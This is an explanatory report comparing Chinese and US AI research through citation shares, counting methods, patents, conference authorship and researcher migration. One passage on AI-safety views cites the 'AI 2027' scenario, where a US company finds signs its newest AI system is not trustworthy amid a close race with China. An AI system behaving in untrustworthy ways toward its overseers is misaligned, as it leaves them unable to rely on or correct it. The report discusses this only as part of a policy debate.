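# Has China overtaken the US in the quality of AI research?

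## Who says China has overtaken the US, and what do they measure?

Since about 2017, researchers, investors and officials have argued over whether China has caught up with or passed the United States in artificial intelligence (AI) research. People who think China is ahead usually point out that researchers there publish more AI papers than researchers in the US, and that their papers collect more citations in total. People who think the US is ahead point to the most capable AI models, which American companies build, to the leading researchers who choose to work in the US, and to the research that companies do but never publish.

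These claims can all be true at once. Much of the disagreement is over which of these measures reflect research quality, and some of it is confusion. In April 2026, Cheng (2026) reported in *Report affirms China's AI rise*, an article for the state newspaper China Daily, that China had 20.6% of the world's citations to AI papers and the US had 12.6%. Five months later, Chan and Castillo (2026) wrote in the Associated Press article *As the world debates the risks of AI* that the US had outpaced China in citations.

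### The measures, and two ways to count

A citation is a reference from one paper to an earlier one. Bibliometrics measures research by counting papers, citations and authors, and is based on the idea that researchers mostly cite work they found useful. Michael Sellitto, then deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), argued in the institute's *AI Report* (2021) that citations show whether ideas are "novel and have impact", while a count of papers may only show that a country has many people writing them.

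Analysts who want to measure quality often count only highly cited papers, meaning those in the top 10%, 5% or 1% of their field and year by number of citations. The choice of threshold can affect a country's ranking, because a country that produces a lot of solid work can do well in the top 10% and still produce few of the papers in the top 1%.

The comparison also depends on where papers appear. Most leading AI work appears at a few selective, peer-reviewed conferences (chiefly NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and CVPR), and much less of it in journals. When Sellitto spoke, China had just passed the US in its share of journal citations, but American conference papers were still more numerous and more heavily cited. Sellitto called the story "not entirely clear".

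The other side of the argument mostly compares AI models rather than papers. It uses the model gap, which is how far the best Chinese model trails the best US model, either in test scores or in the months a Chinese company takes to match an American result. The gap is an indirect measure of research, since a good model also takes money, chips and engineering. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best performance of its time. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are available to everyone.

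National totals also depend on how papers with authors in several countries are counted. Full counting credits a whole paper to every country with an author on it. This counts some papers more than once, so national shares add up to more than 100%. Fractional counting splits one credit equally among the authors. If a paper had two authors in the US and one in China, full counting would give each country 1 credit, while fractional counting would give the US 2/3 and China 1/3. Full counting favours countries whose researchers often work with foreigners, even when they contribute little. Fractional counting comes closer to each country's contribution, on the rough assumption that all the authors did equal amounts of work.

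### How opinion moved between 2017 and 2026

On July 20, 2017, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), China was to be in step with the world's advanced level by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic theory and lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and be the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030. People constantly quote the 2030 goal, but much less often the drafters' view of China's starting point. The drafters wrote that China already ranked second in the world in numbers of papers and patents but lacked "major original results" in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. Foreign sceptics made the same distinction between volume and originality for years afterwards.

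The best-known forecast of a Chinese lead came a year later from Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist and venture capitalist who had run Google's business in China. Lee's book *AI Superpowers* (2018) was about a lead in implementing AI, not in research, though it is often cited as a claim about Chinese research. Fortune (2018) summarized its argument as AI moving from an "Age of Discovery" to an "Age of Implementation", in which engineers would need only to be competent. At a conference that November, Lee described a race over who can "implement faster and better not who can invent better" and said that China's large population and abundant data gave it the advantage (Fortune, 2018). In The Register's *China will overtake America as leading AI superpower, warns ex-Google Beijing bigwig* (2018), Lee predicted that China would overtake the US in five years but granted that America still dominated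 research.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist then at Oxford, listed "China is winning the AI arms race" among the myths about Chinese AI in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018). Ding divided AI development into four drivers: hardware, data, research and algorithms, and the commercial sector. For each driver, Ding chose proxy measures, calculated each country's share of the world total, and combined the shares into an index from 0 to 100. China scored 17 and the US 33. China led only in data, and data would have needed more than four times the weight of each other driver for the two countries' scores to be equal.

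Ding called the index a first-cut estimate. It measured shares of the world's capabilities, so size weighed heavily in it. The news site Axios still ran its story under the headline *Chinese AI is half as good as U.S. capability, report says* (2018), which treated a ratio of quantities as a measure of quality. Others have since made the same mistake many times in China's favour.

In 2019 the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit in Seattle, forecast that China would soon pass the US in highly cited papers. Lee thought this premature, telling MIT Technology Review that "the time horizon is farther out" and that most of the world's most influential AI scientists were still in the US. Zheng Nanning, who directed an AI institute at Xi'an Jiaotong University, guessed in Scientific American's *Will China Overtake the U.S. in Artificial Intelligence Research?* that China would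 need another five to ten years to match American and British innovation in fundamental theory and algorithms.

Ding at first argued mostly that China was behind, but increasingly that people were watching the wrong thing. Ding argues that a technology as general as electricity or AI makes a country powerful when it spreads through the whole economy, and that being first to invent it matters less. Lee had said something very similar, but the two disagree about which country spreads technology better. Lee thought China would, because of its entrepreneurs and its data. Ding, in *China's AI Implementation Gap*, points to China's limited adoption of earlier information technologies and to regulatory obstacles. Ding says a country that innovates well but spreads its innovations badly has a "diffusion deficit", and argues, in a passage that ChinaTalk quotes, that such a country is less likely to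 sustain its rise than counts of its innovations suggest. If Ding is right, China could lead on every measure of research papers and still not become the more powerful country.

In December 2024, in Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy*, Ding still called the belief that China was poised to overtake the US an illusion and described China as a "fast follower". A month later DeepSeek, a Chinese startup, released a reasoning model that it said it had trained more cheaply and on less advanced chips than its Western rivals. American policymakers and commentators called this a "Sputnik moment". (Two professors who advised on China's 2017 plan had used the same phrase about AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.) The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, considered DeepSeek's technical advances overstated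 and thought the shock reflected American complacency more than DeepSeek's achievement.

Lee revised the forecast again in the Kathmandu Post's *DeepSeek narrows China-US AI gap to three months* (2025), saying that China had been six to nine months behind "in everything" before DeepSeek, but was now perhaps three months behind in some core technologies and ahead in a few areas. By November 2026, Lee's estimate of the gap was larger. Lee told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’*, that China's open-weight models were six to 12 months behind the biggest American companies, and that the US was "way ahead" on breakthroughs. The two estimates cover different things, so they do not prove that China fell further behind between them. Lee runs a Chinese AI company and invests in others, and is the person most associated with the idea of a Chinese lead, but has held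 for eight years that America is better at discovery.

Ding's view also changed little. In an early 2026 interview with the South China Morning Post, which a blog reprinted as *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding described the contest as a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades.

The American public now disagrees with most of the specialists. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a late-June survey of 3,488 US adults on which country was more advanced in developing AI. China was chosen by 36% and the US by only 12%, while 18% called the two about equal and 33% were not sure. Democrats chose China more often than Republicans did (43% against 30%), but China led the US by a wide margin in both parties. People who use AI chatbots, most of whom probably know American products, chose China exactly as often as people who do not. On the day Pew published the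 results, President Trump told an audience in Washington "We're leading China" (Seth, 2026, *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals*). Pew did not ask about research, so the result is evidence only of China's reputation.

### What people want the numbers for

Most people who cite these figures want a government to act. Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute used its 2019 forecast to argue for more federal research money and for visas for AI students and experts. Two years later, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), set up by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, asked for much more on similar grounds. In NSCAI's *Chapter 9*, the commissioners accepted that the leading indexes generally put the US ahead, but they worried that the trend gave China a reasonable chance of becoming the leading centre of AI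 innovation within a decade. They noted that federal research spending had fallen from a peak above 2% of GDP to 0.7% in 2018, and asked for a national technology strategy and a White House council, chaired by the vice president, to run it. Elsewhere in the final report, as quoted by The Washington Times (2021), they called China "an AI peer in many areas".

Congress has mostly cited the gap between US and Chinese models, and mostly to argue for export controls, the rules that keep the best American chips out of China. In April 2025 the House committee on China published an investigation of DeepSeek, which put the American lead nearer three months than the 18 often cited, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. Business Now reported that the three-month figure came from a single US AI executive. The committee recommended wider controls and better enforcement, as described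 in PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security*. But a three-month gap could equally be a sign that the existing controls had not worked.

A year later, the House Select Committee on China put more weight on how China keeps up. In *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026), it accused China of smuggling chips and of extracting the abilities of American models through "industrial-scale fraud". It backed four bills, including one that would require export licences for advanced AI chips bound for countries of concern and another that would let the Commerce Department restrict cloud access to such chips.

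Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the most quoted estimate of 2026 at an event on April 14, when he said the US was three to six months ahead, as reported in the Miami Herald's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*. He meant the remark to be reassuring. He had just dismissed a suggestion that China was catching up fast, and he went on to praise Mythos, a new model from the American company Anthropic, and to predict that the US would soon hold 70 or 80% of the world's computing power. Within three days, Cheng cited the same estimate in China Daily as an American admission that the lead had nearly gone.

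Two think-tank witnesses gave the House committee similar estimates that week but explained the gap very differently. Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution said Chinese models trailed US models by "several months or more". *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood's (2026) testimony for the America First Policy Institute, put the gap at about seven months, a figure from the research group Epoch AI.

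Chan and Mahmood disagreed about why the gap was so small. Chan thought distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, could explain only part of China's progress. Chan cited published papers that American researchers respect and the large Chinese presence at NeurIPS as signs of "genuine innovations". On this view, export controls buy time at best, and Washington should put most of its effort into strengthening American AI. Mahmood held that Chinese AI was "largely founded" on distillation, and asked for government offices with enough AI expertise to counter it. They also disagreed about Chinese-trained researchers, whom Chan saw as evidence of strength, while Mahmood considered the many who work in American laboratories an espionage risk.

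Mahmood's main numerical argument is that China's lag has been too steady for independent work, since a copier would always stay a few months behind. But a constant shortage of chips, which Chan described in testimony, might have the same effect. Mahmood conceded that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds China up.

Other think tanks start from publications but recommend different policies. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) found that China led in research volume while American firms were better at turning research into products. ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in AI?* (2024) counts 61 notable American machine learning models in 2023 and 15 Chinese ones. The report advises policymakers to fund a national AI strategy and not to make containing China the priority.

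The Quincy Institute's *China's Historic Rise to the Top of the Scientific Ladder* argues for scientific cooperation, citing China's 37,273 articles in leading natural science journals in 2024, compared with 31,930 for the US. Chemistry and physics account for much of China's lead. The note lists AI among the fields in which the US is still strong, so it does not support the claim that China leads in AI.

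Chinese state media have found their strongest evidence in Stanford's annual AI Index. Xinhua's headline, *China leads in AI publications, patents* (2026), covers only measures on which China came first, although the article also mentions that the US produces more top models and higher-impact patents. Cheng went further, reading the Stanford report as "the end of a long-assumed US lead in AI". Cheng gave China's 74.2% share of AI patents but left out how often later patents cite them. American patents receive more than half of those citations worldwide, as CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* (2026) pointed out. Cheng also wrote of China's "growing dominance in high-impact papers", although the article's own figures gave China 41 of the 100 most-cited papers and the US 46. Cheng's article recommends no particular policy but attributes China's speed to coordination between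 universities, industry and government.

Chinese academics can be much harsher about that system. One warned in July 2026 that China had to overhaul how it innovates or risk a decline in its power (Zhou, 2026, *Why AI race with US is a ‘knockout game’*).

Writers on AI safety, who fear that people could lose control of very capable systems, care far more about the gap between American and Chinese models than about citations, because the danger they fear comes from what a system can do. They and their opponents draw opposite lessons from a narrow gap. One argument is that if China is only a few months behind, an American company that stops for half a year of safety testing loses the lead, so the US cannot slow down. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, focuses on the choice of whether to slow down when an American company finds signs that its newest system is not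 trustworthy and a Chinese rival is months behind.

The same gap of a few months can also support the opposite argument. If neither country can safely slow down alone, both need an agreement to slow down together, and a close race gives each something to gain from one. Treasury Secretary Bessent disagrees that a close race helps. In May 2026 he told CNBC, in remarks a blog reposted as *Bessent* (2026), that the two countries would start talks on keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, and that China was willing to talk "because we are in the lead".

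## Do citations, journals and patents put China ahead?

### The 2019 forecast

The Allen Institute's 2019 forecast is useful because it gave dates that people can now check. In *China May Overtake US in AI Research*, Cady and Etzioni ranked each year's AI papers by citations and calculated each country's share of the most-cited ones. The American share of the top 10% fell from 47% in 1982 to 29% in 2018, while China's rose to 26.5%. They then fitted straight lines to the last five years of data and projected that China would overtake the US in early 2020 for the top 10% and in 2025 for the top 1%.

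Cady and Etzioni used full counting and mostly relied on web addresses to decide where a paper came from. An institution counted as American if its address ended in .com or .edu. It counted as Chinese if its address ended in .cn or .hk, or if its name contained "China", "Chinese" or a listed name such as Beijing or Wuhan.

These rules counted Alibaba, a Chinese company, as American because it had a .com address, and would have done the same for a European company with one. They did not count American government laboratories (.gov) or nonprofits with .org addresses, including the Allen Institute itself, as American. Cady and Etzioni thought the .com problem was small, since fewer than 2% of Chinese papers and 5.2% of American ones had an author at a .com address. They also thought papers rarely counted for both countries, since only about 5.5% of American papers did. But such papers are much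 more common among highly cited papers, so full counting matters more there.

Timing was probably a bigger weakness. The data dated from February 21, 2019, so the 2018 papers had been collecting citations for only two to 14 months.

Forecasting with straight lines was also risky. Hung's *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* uses fractional counting and data from OpenAlex, the successor to the database behind the forecast. It gives China 28.7% of the world's AI papers in 2010, 17.0% in 2015 and 35.9% in 2025. These figures cover all papers, not just highly cited ones, but a straight line fitted in 2015 would have predicted a Chinese decline, whereas Cady and Etzioni happened to fit theirs during the recovery.

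The top-10% forecast came true anyway, although the exact year is unclear. *U.S. vs. China in Highly Cited AI Research*, a personal data dashboard by Poleg, shows that China has passed the US in the top 10%, using papers up to 2022 and full counting. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, found that China produced half as many top-5% papers as the US in 2010 and drew level in 2019. That is slightly earlier than the forecast, which implied that China would catch up in the top 5% only after 2020. CSET also included preprints, which are papers posted online without peer review. This should have helped the US, because private AI laboratories often publish that way.

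### The most-cited papers of 2024

The citation shares that China Daily quoted, 20.6% for China and 12.6% for the US, come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which covers about 258,000 English-language AI publications from 2024. Europe's share was 19.5%. But China published 17.8% of the papers and the US 7.3%. On these figures, the average American paper received about 50% more citations than the average Chinese one.

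Missing data may explain part of that advantage. The database listed no country for any author on 39% of the publications. That share jumped in 2024, and Stanford HAI thinks this is probably because the database's coverage changed. In the same year, the American share of papers fell by three percentage points, while the American share of citations hardly changed. If the American papers that lost their country labels were mostly little-cited ones, the average number of citations per American paper would have risen without any change in the research.

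The missing country labels also explain why published estimates of China's output differ so much. If we leave out papers with no known country, China's share in the Stanford data rises from 18% to 29% and the American share from 7% to 12%. Hung, who could only use papers with known affiliations, puts China at 33% in 2024.

Hung disagrees with Stanford HAI about average citations, though. In Hung's data, Chinese papers have averaged more citations than American ones since about 2019, and the 2025 averages are 38 for China and 15 for the US. If these are averages for papers published in 2025, they are hard to believe, because Hung downloaded the data in early 2026 and few papers are cited 38 times that quickly. Hung also estimates that China had about 48% of high-impact papers in 2025 and the US 13–14%, out of the total for 11 countries and the European Union. "High-impact" here means roughly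 the top quarter by citations per year, a much lower bar than in the other studies. This estimate relies on the same citation data, so it warrants some of the same caution.

The US still had more of the most-cited AI papers than China in 2024, but its lead had shrunk every year since 2021. Of the 100 papers on Stanford HAI's list for 2024, 46 have an author at an American institution and 41 have an author at a Chinese one. The US led 64 to 33 in 2021, 58 to 34 in 2022 and 50 to 34 in 2023.

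A lead of five papers is small enough to depend on how Stanford HAI made the list. According to the methods appendix, it cut the 150 most-cited papers to 100 through "careful review", which leaves room for judgment. It also assigned each organization to the country of its headquarters, so a paper from Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing would count as American. Microsoft contributed to five of the 100 papers and Google to seven.

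Counting Hong Kong as part of China, as Cady and Etzioni did, could put China ahead of the US. Stanford HAI lists Hong Kong separately, with 15 papers, but it counts a paper for every place with an author on it, so some of the 15 may also be among China's 41. Adding Hong Kong would leave China at 41 if all 15 papers also had a mainland author, and raise it to 56 if none did. China would move ahead of the US if at least six had no mainland author. That number can't be worked out from the national totals, so either country could be first.

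The list also does not settle their forecast for the top 1%, which would be about 2,580 of the 258,000 papers. The 100 most-cited papers are only the top 0.04%, a group so small that a few very famous papers can decide the ranking. The forecast was for 2025, and that year's papers have not had long to collect citations. It would be surprising if the US still led in the top 1%, given how close the two countries are in the top 100 and how far ahead China is in wider groups, but that is an inference from other thresholds. The top 100 also leaves out anything that companies chose not to publish, and industry's share of the list has shrunk.

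### ASPI's tracker and the Nature Index

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, reports a much larger Chinese lead. Its Critical Technology Tracker counts papers in the top 10% by citations in each of 74 technologies. China came first in 69 of them in the 2026 update, which covers 2021 to 2025, up from 66 in the previous update, according to *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker*, an article on ASPI's commentary site, The Strategist. One of the three technologies where China newly took the lead was natural language processing, the field behind chatbots, in which the US had been narrowly ahead.

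ASPI also rates the risk that the leading country will gain a monopoly in a technology. It rates the risk as high when that country publishes more than three times as many highly cited papers as the runner-up and has at least eight of the world's top ten institutions. Capital Brief's *China dominates in technology research* reported that generative AI and computer vision were already rated high-risk in the 2025 update. Machine learning and advanced data analytics joined them in 2026.

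ASPI finds that China has more than three times as many top-10% papers in machine learning as any other country, but Stanford HAI's list of the 100 most-cited AI papers includes slightly fewer from China than from the US. These results are compatible because a country can lead in the number of good papers without leading in the few that nearly everyone cites.

The word "monopoly" is harder to defend. Anyone can read a published paper, and American companies build the most capable generative models even though ASPI gives China a high monopoly risk in that field. ASPI's analysts wrote in The Strategist in 2025 that the tracker measures research performance, not a country's overall strength. China ranks first in research on advanced aircraft engines, but Lin, a researcher quoted in *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies*, a Nature news report reposted by e-mc2.gr, warned that highly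 cited papers do not necessarily lead to engineering skill or commercial success.

Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators have repeatedly accused ASPI of promoting a "China threat" narrative. ASPI uses the tracker's results to argue for more research spending in Western countries, but that has no bearing on whether it counted the papers correctly.

The Nature Index tracks articles in journals that researchers have picked for their quality, regardless of how often those articles are cited. Its main metric, Share, is a fractional count. China's Share for 2024 was 32,122 and the US Share was 22,083 in 145 health and natural science journals, according to Nature Index text that the Ukrainian institute UkrINTEI reposted. The Springer Nature press release *Nature Index expands to applied and social sciences* (2026) reports that China's output grew by 22.4% in 2025 and that nine of the top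 ten institutions are now Chinese.

None of this shows that China leads in AI. The index now divides research into seven broad subjects, and AI is not one of them. Xinhua's *China remains world's top contributor to high-quality research* (2026) reports that China came first in five, including chemistry, physical sciences and applied sciences. A country could do very well in all five without publishing an important paper on machine learning. The index also suits AI poorly because most leading AI work appears at conferences, and even after Springer Nature added applied science in 2026, the index covered 177 journals and only one conference.

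### Do citations overstate the quality of Chinese papers?

The most obvious reason to distrust these figures is home bias, the tendency of researchers to cite work from their own country more than its merit alone would explain. CSET found that highly cited Chinese papers got 65% of their citations from within China. Hung's data suggest that China was then publishing about a fifth of the world's AI papers, so if nationality didn't affect whom researchers cited, China's share of the citations should have been closer to a fifth.

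Some of that excess has innocent causes. Researchers cite people who work on the same problems, and if a problem is especially popular in China, much of the relevant work will be Chinese. Americans cite each other as well. CSET found that American papers still received more international citations than Chinese ones, but attributed this to closer ties between the US and other leading producers of AI research. Those ties may bring citations that have little to do with merit.

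Home bias matters more as a country's number of researchers grows. Highly cited papers are those with the most total citations, and a Chinese paper now has a very large domestic audience that might cite it. China's share of highly cited papers could therefore rise with the number of Chinese researchers, even if the work got no better. Cady and Etzioni saw the problem in 2019 and said their team would study whether it would speed up China's rise.

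The main reply is that home bias cannot explain citations from abroad, and CSET found that international citations to highly cited Chinese papers rose steadily over the decade it studied. The databases also leave out some domestic citations. The *Country Activity Tracker*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, relies mainly on English-language sources and misses many Chinese-language publications, and Stanford HAI counts only papers in English. Most of the missing papers presumably cite Chinese work, so including them would raise both China's citation total and the domestic share of it.

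Fraud is harder to assess. Paper mills sell fake papers or places on author lists, and groups of researchers sometimes agree to cite each other. Cady and Etzioni, Hung and Stanford HAI describe no step for removing such papers from their data. Fraud would distort the comparison only if it were more common in one country than the other. It should matter least at the top, where a paper needs far more citations than anyone is likely to buy, but a top-10% or top-25% threshold is easier to reach by cheating. These studies don't estimate how much of China's lead at those levels is genuine, though paper mills would have to operate on an enormous scale to account for a threefold lead in machine learning.

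Another objection is that China's highly cited papers are more applied. CSET grouped papers by topic and found that China's were concentrated in general-purpose computer vision and in AI for surveillance and industry. American papers were more common in topics such as AI ethics and safety and new deep learning methods, including transformers (the design behind today's chatbots). This fits the old complaint that Chinese researchers improve on ideas that others had first. Cady and Etzioni also found the US "firmly ahead" in best paper awards, which committees decide, although Chinese authors had won several.

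But applied work is not necessarily worse, and computer vision is a central part of AI. CSET's data also end in 2019, before most of the current work on large language models, so they are weaker evidence of what Chinese researchers do now. The topic mix is a good reason to doubt that equal citations mean equal originality, but not to dismiss the citations altogether.

### Patents

China's lead in patents is larger than its lead in papers, but it tells us less about research. Stanford HAI counted 131,121 AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, of which China had 74% and the US 12%. In 2015 the US had 43%. These figures depend on what counts as an AI patent. In *AI Patents in the United States and China*, Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that the US patent office's own classifier missed more than 60% of AI patents, and trained a language model that identified 91% of them in tests. *China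 Leads the World in AI Patents*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford centre on China's economy, reports that this model identified 183,302 AI patents among those China granted in 2023 and 48,197 among those the US granted. China is far ahead on both counts, by about four to one in these figures and six to one in Stanford HAI's.

The US does much better on patent citations. American AI patents received 52% of the citations from later patents, and Chinese ones received 30%. Comparing those figures directly with China's 74% of grants, as people often do, is misleading because the citation shares cover all AI patents granted from 2010 to 2024. Many of the American patents are older and have had longer to collect citations.

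In a Stanford HAI comparison that allows for age, 19% of American patents remain uncited after ten years, compared with 44% of Chinese ones, so age does not fully explain the gap. Citation habits may explain part of it. Most patent citations are domestic, and American applicants must legally disclose relevant earlier inventions they know about, which leads to long reference lists.

Critics of Chinese patents say that subsidies and official targets encourage people to file worthless ones. Fang and colleagues tested this by measuring how much a company's share price moved when it received a patent. In both countries investors valued AI patents above other patents, though the average Chinese patent was worth less than the average American one. This is fairly good evidence that the AI patents of listed Chinese companies are not junk. It is not direct evidence about universities, which have no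 shares, although according to the SCCEI brief the result covers them. For universities and state-owned companies, Fang and colleagues used citations instead, and found that private Chinese companies were slightly more likely to cite patents from those two groups than patents from other private companies.

Stanford HAI and SCCEI appear to contradict each other about which country learns more from the other. Stanford HAI reports that American filings often cite Chinese patents, while Chinese filings cite American ones far less. SCCEI, in a brief summarizing Fang and colleagues, reports that Chinese AI inventors cite American work much more intensively than American inventors cite Chinese work.

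Stanford HAI counts total citations to AI patents, while Fang and colleagues compare how often AI patents cite foreign and domestic patents. For China, they divide the number of Chinese inventors' citations to American patents by the number of American patents available to cite, do the same for citations to Chinese patents, and divide the first rate by the second. A score of 1 means Chinese inventors cite both countries' patents at the same rate.

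Suppose that each country has the same number of patents to cite. American inventors cite American patents 1,000 times and Chinese patents 100 times, while Chinese inventors cite Chinese patents 100 times and American patents 50 times. American inventors then cite Chinese patents twice as often as Chinese inventors cite American ones. But the American score is 0.1 (100/1,000) and the Chinese score is 0.5 (50/100), so Chinese inventors depend more on foreign work. Both findings can therefore be true, though this may not be the whole explanation.

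The relative measure is more informative about who is ahead, because one country's longer reference lists do not distort it. On that measure, Chinese inventors rely on American patents more in AI than in other fields, and American inventors rely on Chinese patents less in AI than in other fields.

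## Who writes the top conference papers, and which country gets the credit?

The author lists of conference papers are better evidence of which country is ahead in AI than journals or patents. By this measure, the US used to have a clear lead. CSET found that the American share of papers at 13 top AI conferences fell only from 55% to 51% between 2010 and 2019, while China's rose from 13% to 31%. China has since caught up, but whether it has passed the US depends on the conference and, to a surprising degree, on the counting method.

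### Three counts of NeurIPS 2025

Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview*, a page on a website that compiles conference statistics, lists 12,046 author entries for China and 9,058 for the US, counting each person once per paper. The US is narrowly ahead in number of papers, with about 2,450 to China's 2,370. The Economist counted only first authors, by the country where they worked, and had China ahead by 2,152 to 1,810.

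These results are consistent if China tends to have more authors than the US on each paper it contributes to. Suppose five researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing write a paper with one at Stanford. A count that gives each country one credit per paper gives China and the US one each, while a count of author entries gives China five and the US one. A first-author count credits only the country where the first author works.

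Dividing author entries by papers gives about 5.1 Chinese authors per Chinese paper and 3.7 American authors per American paper. Perhaps Chinese teams are larger. Americans may also join more papers led by people elsewhere, in which case counting papers overstates the US contribution.

The first-author count is probably the best guide of the three, because in machine learning the first author has usually done most of the work. But it leaves out the senior researcher who chose the problem and obtained the funding.

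### ICLR, ICML and CVPR

China's lead looks larger at ICLR 2026. The computer scientist Dmytro Lopushanskyy charted the 50 institutions with the most papers there. Mainland China had about 44% of the total, Hong Kong 7.7% and the US 32%, according to the South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’*.

Lopushanskyy gave every institution a full credit for each paper it contributed to, so a paper by three Chinese universities gave China three credits. Ordinary full counting by country would have given it one. When Lopushanskyy split each paper's credit among its institutions, mainland China had 28.1% of the credit and the US had 28.3%.

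The newspaper called that neck and neck, but it is close only when Hong Kong is left out. Adding Hong Kong puts China in front if Hong Kong's share is more than 0.2%, which it almost certainly is, given its 7.7% on the first count.

Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview* lists 11,395 author entries for China, more than twice the 5,251 for the US. The Chinese figure must include Hong Kong, which is not listed separately even though two of its universities have 869 entries between them, more than fourth-placed Singapore. The ratio is hard to trust because the site probably lacks a country for many authors. The eight countries with the most entries together have only 3.7 per accepted paper, compared with 5.0 at NeurIPS. If the missing authors are disproportionately American, China's lead is smaller than it looks.

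The US still led China at ICML in 2025, but by much less than a year earlier. Paper Copilot's *ICML 2024 Venue Overview* lists 4,639 author entries for the US and 3,106 for China, and its *ICML 2025 Venue Overview* lists 5,920 and 5,521. Another drop of that size in the US lead would put China ahead.

China's widest lead is at CVPR, the main computer vision conference, as expected given how much Chinese research is in that field. Paper Copilot's *CVPR 2025 Venue Overview* lists 8,192 entries for China and 2,966 for the US. For 2026, Huang, in *Guangdong Takes Center Stage at CVPR*, reports 23,233 authors from China and 7,556 from the US. However, those figures come from submission data, so they include people whose papers the conference rejected. CVPR (2026) accepted only 4,089 of 16,092 submissions.

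### What acceptance shows about quality

Conferences accept a paper when a few reviewers, and a more senior researcher who weighs their reviews, prefer it to most other submissions. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions to its main track in 2025, or 24.5%, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). ICLR (2026) accepted 27.4%.

NeurIPS's acceptance rate was on par with previous years. If the rate stays roughly constant while submissions grow, the number of accepted papers grows too, and a country can raise its share by having more competent researchers submit more papers. That is an achievement, but it is easier to place a paper in the top quarter of submissions than among the year's most-cited papers, and we should expect China to do better on acceptances than on citations.

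Reviewing is also noisy. The NeurIPS chairs acknowledged that some individual decisions might look wrong in hindsight, and the ICLR chairs had to deal with AI-written submissions and reviews. Across thousands of papers, random mistakes should mostly cancel out rather than favour either country.

ICLR selected about 4% of its accepted papers for oral presentation in 2026, and the rest were posters. In AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026), Chinese institutions account for about 40% of author affiliations on posters and 30% on orals, while American institutions account for about 30% on posters and 40% on orals. Relative to its share of posters, the US therefore had about 1.8 times as many orals as China. With 223 orals, chance is an unlikely explanation. Fame might explain part of the difference. Reviewers are not supposed to know who wrote a paper, but papers from well-known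 laboratories often circulate online before review.

The US also leads in awards, though there are few of them. Of the three papers that ICLR honoured in 2026, two came from the US, one from Europe and none from China. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) reports that the three best papers at NeurIPS 2025 had lead authors from Qwen (the AI team of the Chinese company Alibaba), Princeton and the University of Washington.

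CVPR's 2026 awards were more mixed. Huang reports that the best paper came from Google DeepMind and two British universities, and that teams from Meta and Nvidia received honourable mentions. Both student awards went to teams led from Chinese universities, one made up mostly of undergraduates. Across the three conferences, American institutions led six of the 11 winning papers and Chinese institutions led three. So the US does better when the selection is stricter, as it does with citations.

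### Where the authors trained and where they work

All these counts credit a country with work done there. MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025, also asked where the researchers came from. Its Global AI Talent Tracker sampled authors at NeurIPS in 2019 and 2022 and used the country of a person's first degree as a rough stand-in for origin.

Damien Ma and Binyi Yang continued the series in September 2026 with *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* for the Carnegie Endowment. They counted 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025 and used AI tools to trace more than 10,000 of them, compared with 675 people in the 2019 sample.

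They found that 41% of the authors worked in China and 34% in the US, compared with 27% and 46% in 2022. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, give slightly different figures for 2022 (28% and 42%), but the difference is much too small to affect the reversal. They put the 2019 shares at 11% for China and 59% for the US.

China's lead here does not appear to come only from longer author lists. Each paper has only one first author, and The Economist's 2,152 and 1,810 first authors account for 41% and 34% of the 5,290 main-track papers.

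China's lead in training researchers is much larger. Of the 2025 authors, 57% had a first degree from China, up 11 percentage points in three years, compared with 13% from the US. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites The Economist's lower figure of half of presenting researchers.

A growing share of authors with Chinese first degrees now stay in China or go back. The share at Chinese institutions rose from 37% in 2019 to 57% in 2022 and 69% in 2025. Ma and Yang think the reasons are probably better jobs in China and tighter American visa rules.

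Even so, the US still gains researchers through migration and China still loses them. Of every 1,000 authors in 2025, about 570 took their first degree in China. About 393 of them work there and 177 work abroad. About 17 people from elsewhere work in China, which brings its total to 410. About 130 authors took their first degree in the US, and 116 of them work there. Another 224 with foreign degrees bring the US total to 340. China has more researchers than the US despite a net loss of 160 because it trains more than four times as many.

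The Carnegie Endowment describes this as a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the US "in 2025" and a net loss of 1,729 for China. Each figure is probably the number of sampled authors working in the country minus the number with first degrees from there, not the net number who moved that year. In a sample of about 10,300, the published percentages give roughly +2,160 and −1,640, close to both figures once we allow for rounding. Many of these people moved long ago, so the US could keep showing a net gain for years after new researchers stopped coming.

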